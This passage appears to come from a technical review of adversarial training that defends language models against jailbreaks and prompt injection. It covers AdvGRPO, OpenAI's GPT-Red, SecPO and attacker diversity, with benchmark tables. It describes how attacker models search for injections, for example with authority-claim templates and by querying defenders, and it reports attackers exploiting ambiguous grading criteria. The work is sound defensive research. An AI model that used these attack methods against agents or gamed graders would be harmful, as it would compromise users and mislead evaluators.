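Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their defender with Self-RedTeam and with AdvGame, a 2025 method that trains two models on pairs of better and worse outputs. All the defenders started from Qwen2.5 7B. The table gives the share of prompts in four test sets that drew a harmful answer, and the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the model answered. The figures for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame come from the AdvGame paper.

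| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 22.0% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 93.6% |

AdvGame's defender was the most robust but refused nearly a fifth of the XSTest requests. AdvGRPO's defender answered almost as many of them as the original model did, and training against the larger attacker produced a more robust defender on all four sets. However, that defender answered 88.8% of the harmless requests from WildJailbreak, compared with 99.2% before training.

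All four safety tests use fixed prompts, so they measure how the defenders handle existing attacks but not how they would handle a new search. Yoo and Qi's classifier resisted most stored TextFooler texts but not a new TextFooler attack, and these defenders could fail in the same way.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tried co-training without first training the attacker on its own. The defender quickly dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering good ones. Over three runs each, the defender's failure rate on WildJailbreak averaged 32.1% in this setup and 21.8% with the full method. The standard deviations were 16.9 and 5.4 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

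Removing a model's refusals isn't enough to make it a good attacker. Models whose safety training had been removed succeeded against GPT-4.1 in 11% to 55% of cases. AdvGRPO's best attacker, which can adapt over five turns of conversation, succeeded in about 90%.

### GPT-Red: training and querying together

Wallace and colleagues, at OpenAI, combined a trained attacker with a search at the time of attack. They started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained it with about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's recent main models. One round of training works as follows:

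1. A program chooses a task, a defender and a place for the attack, such as the body of one email. It gives the attacker a goal, such as leaking simulated private data.
2. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads what the defender did and revises the draft. It can write code to test many variants.
3. The attacker submits one final attack. Programs and judge models check that it stays within the rules, and an invalid attack earns zero.
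4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if the attack succeeds, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the user's task.
5. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Because the attacker queries the defender in step 2, this inner search is stronger than one draw from a generator. The attacker sees the defender's actions and often its token probabilities, which can show progress before an attack works. In a test with an untrained attacker, repeatedly revising one attack succeeded more often than making the same number of independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. Training improves the attacker's general skill, and the attacker uses the queries to adapt each attack to a particular defender and task.

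Invalid attacks get zero reward, so the attacker gains nothing by leaving $S(x)$. Checking validity is easier than testing for synonyms because a program controls where the attack goes and how long it can be. The check still depends on the success criterion being right. In one task, the developer's instructions banned symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the grading program counted as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit such ambiguities.

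An attacker trained against a single defender often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks, so GPT-Red was trained against many defenders with different weaknesses to make it probe each one. In an early experiment with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to tailor them to each defender.

In smaller experiments on direct injection, Wallace and colleagues compared three attackers for training a defender: a fixed model, a fixed model that could query the defender, and an attacker that learned alongside the defender. Training against the learning attacker produced the most robust defender on held-out tests, and did so fastest.

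### What OpenAI reports for GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues describe generating a set of attacks, training GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and keeping the stronger half for testing. This suggests that GPT-5.6 trained at least partly on stored attacks, which would make its training closer to offline augmentation than to the self-play that produced GPT-Red.

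The following results are the developer's own:

- On the held-out attacks, tasks and domains, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks, and up to 89% in the best case.
- GPT-Red, making new attacks with queries, succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts at indirect injection in scenarios from a 2025 public competition.
- GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack from that competition, after a manual check had corrected one grading error.
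- On direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning, robustness was 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for the older GPT-5.1.

The second result is the most informative because it comes from a new search against the finished model. But GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, and an attacker trained further against GPT-5.6 might do better. The comparisons also use older models rather than a copy of GPT-5.6 trained without these attacks. GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many other ways, so the gain can't all be credited to adversarial training.

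Chen and colleagues independently tested GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had trained with attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red. Their search, with up to 800 attempts per case, succeeded against GPT-5.5 in 11.3% of 80 cases from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks. It succeeded in 90.0% against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's model was unusually robust, but this test also can't separate the effect of adversarial training from the effect of other defences.

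### SecPO: querying without training the attacker

Chen and colleagues considered training an attacker alongside the defender too expensive for almost anyone outside the largest companies. Their inner step instead uses a fixed language model as the attacker and searches by repeated queries. Each training example contains a user's request and some data, with an instruction from another example inserted at the beginning or end of the data.

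The search adapts PAIR. It starts with eight candidate injections based on different templates, such as a claim of authority or a correction to the task. The model in training answers each one, and a judge model scores each answer from 1 to 10 on how far it follows the planted instruction. The attacker then uses the scores and the judge's suggestions to revise each candidate. After 30 rounds and 240 injections, the search keeps the one with the highest score.

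The trainer uses this injection even if it failed, whereas A2T skips failed attacks, so this search is closer to the inner maximisation than A2T's. But the judge's score is not the training loss, so the highest-scoring injection may not have the highest loss.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the whole run took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs. It attacked each example once, against the model's parameters at that point, and made about 4.6 million queries in total. This is feasible because the attacker, the model in training and the judge each process all the examples in a batch in parallel.

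### A loss that doesn't anchor the model to its weakness

Chen and colleagues also changed the loss. The earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, used fixed injection templates and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. Let $y^+$ be the correct answer to the user's request and $y^-$ the answer to the planted instruction. Both losses have the form $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ and

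$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{p_0(y^+\mid z)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{p_0(y^-\mid z)}\right].$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the model in training, $p_0$ is the original undefended model and $x_{\text{inj}}$ is the input with the injection. In DPO, $z$ is $x_{\text{inj}}$, and in SecPO it is the clean input. DPO therefore measures progress from an original model that the injection has already misled, while SecPO compares the model in training with the original model given the clean input.

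Suppose the log-probabilities of the two answers are as follows, with $\beta = 0.1$ as in the experiments.

| Answer | Original model, clean input | Original model, injected input | Model in training, injected input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ($y^+$) | −20 | −60 | −30 |
| Planted ($y^-$) | −100 | −20 | −60 |

For DPO, $m = 0.1\,(30 + 40) = 7$. The gradient is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, which is about 0.001, so training on this example has almost stopped. For SecPO, $m = 0.1\,(-10 - 40) = -5$ and the factor is 0.993, so training continues at nearly full strength. Both losses push in the same direction on any one example, but SecPO gives more weight to examples where the injection had misled the original model. In an experiment that used the same fixed attacks for both losses, DPO lowered the log-probability of the planted answers to about −400, and SecPO lowered it to about −700.

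### Separating the search from the loss

Chen and colleagues tested the models with three attacks they hadn't used in training. The genetic search and the tree search TAP each try up to 800 injections per example. PISmith trains a new attacker by reinforcement learning for each model and makes ten attempts. The table gives the attacks' success rates.

| Model and attack | Fixed attacks, DPO | Searched attacks, DPO | Searched attacks, SecPO |
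|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, genetic | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TAP | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISmith | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, genetic | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, TAP | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, PISmith | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

On the 8B model, searching for attacks lowered the genetic attack's success rate by 60 percentage points, and the new loss lowered it by another 17. The table has no column for the new loss with fixed attacks, so it doesn't show how much the loss would lower the rate without the search.

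The results against PISmith are especially useful because its attacker could learn each defended model's weaknesses. The genetic search and TAP are more like the search used in training, since all three use a language model to revise injections in response to feedback. Average scores on six tests of ordinary ability hardly changed, rising from 46.9% to 47.5% on the 8B model and from 88.9% to 89.1% on the 27B model.

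### Reusing attacks found on a smaller model

Chen and colleagues trained the 27B model without running a new search. They combined the injections they had found while training the 8B model with answers from the 27B model, then trained on this fixed set. This took 7 hours on 8 H200 GPUs, about a fifth of the GPU-hours of the 8B run.

With DPO, the stored attacks lowered the genetic attack's success rate by only 33 points on the 27B model, about half the reduction on the 8B model. The attacks may have been less useful because they were made for another model, as with the stored examples used to retrain classifiers. But the two models also differ in size, original training and training settings, and Chen and colleagues didn't run the search on the 27B model. With SecPO, the success rate fell to 13.3%, almost the same as on the 8B model, so stored attacks can still be valuable, at least with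 a loss that makes better use of them.

The training examples contained only simple instructions, but the protection carried over to agents. The genetic search succeeded against the 27B model in 8.8% of the 80 AgentDojo cases, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 17%. After Meta-SecAlign, the search succeeded in 78.8%. The attacks that still worked often presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of 140 successful attacks on another benchmark, the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's instruction.

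### Six embedding attacks that didn't help

Chen and colleagues first tried an inner search over embeddings that needed less compute. They added ten adjustable vectors to each injection and used gradient steps to make the planted answer more likely, then trained the 8B model with DPO. They tested three positions for the vectors, with five or ten steps each. The table shows how often a set of fixed text attacks succeeded after this training.

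| Position of the vectors | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered through the injection | 7.0% | 4.4% |
| Between sentences | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| At the end | 4.4% | 2.2% |

Training on fixed text attacks gave 1.8%, lower than all six. Embedding attacks could also damage the model. With ten steps between sentences, its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell to 25.9%, compared with 46.7% after training on fixed text attacks.

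This is weaker evidence against embedding attacks than it seems. The model trained on fixed attacks did best on this test, yet the genetic search broke it in 89.1% of cases, so doing well on the test is little evidence of robustness to a search. Chen and colleagues also added vectors and trained with DPO, whereas CAT perturbs the embeddings of the existing tokens and uses a different loss. The experiment shows that these six versions weren't worth pursuing for prompt injection, but it doesn't contradict CAT's results on jailbreaks.

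### Attackers that repeat themselves

A trained attacker can become more successful and less varied at the same time. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that AdvGRPO's attacker settled on a few ways of framing a request, and suggest that this is why their defender remained weak on the DAN prompts. They tried two methods that keep a model's choice of tokens more random. One made the attacks slightly more varied but was hard to tune. The other left the main strategy unchanged, which can happen even when the wording varies.

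Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the effect in three training runs. Each trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen attacker against a smaller defender, Phi-4-mini. The attacker received a reward of 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise, with no reward for variety. Each of the 12 rounds updated the attacker twice and the defender once.

To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 harmful behaviours it hadn't trained on, converted the attacks to vectors and averaged the distances between attacks for the same behaviour. Dividing this average by the untrained attacker's gives the share of variety retained.

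| Run | Round 4 | Round 8 | Round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 |

By round 12, all three attackers had lost more than a third of their variety, while their first-attempt success rate against the original defender had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two runs, variety first rose well above its starting level, so a much shorter experiment could have suggested that variety increases. Tava decided to stop after seeing that variety had fallen below the chosen threshold, which makes the reported confidence intervals less reliable. The distances measure how different the texts are, which isn't quite the same as how many different weaknesses they exploit.

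Repetitive attacks weaken the inner maximisation because the defender trains only on what the attacker generates. Suppose trick A works 60% of the time and trick B works 50% of the time. An attacker rewarded only for success shifts towards A until only one in 1,000 of its attacks uses B. The defender then learns to resist A, and the success rate of attacks in training falls to about 10%, although B would still work 50% of the time.

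The attacker could return to B, but only after sampling it and learning that it works better. A group of 16 attacks has only a 1.6% chance of including B. If the attacker had kept using each trick half the time, nearly every group would include both. Low attack success during training can therefore mean either that the defender is robust or that the attacker has stopped exploring.

Training can narrow an attacker to a single trick. GPT-Red trains against many defenders, so relying on one trick works less well, and Gao and colleagues' dialogue game kept old attacks in training so that the defender wouldn't lose its resistance to them. Bullwinkel and colleagues propose an explicit reward for new strategies but haven't tested it. SecPO's attacker isn't trained, so it can't narrow in this way, and it starts each search from eight different templates. But it also can't learn from one example to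 the next, and in OpenAI's comparison, training against a learning attacker produced a more robust defender than training against a fixed attacker, even though both could query the defender.
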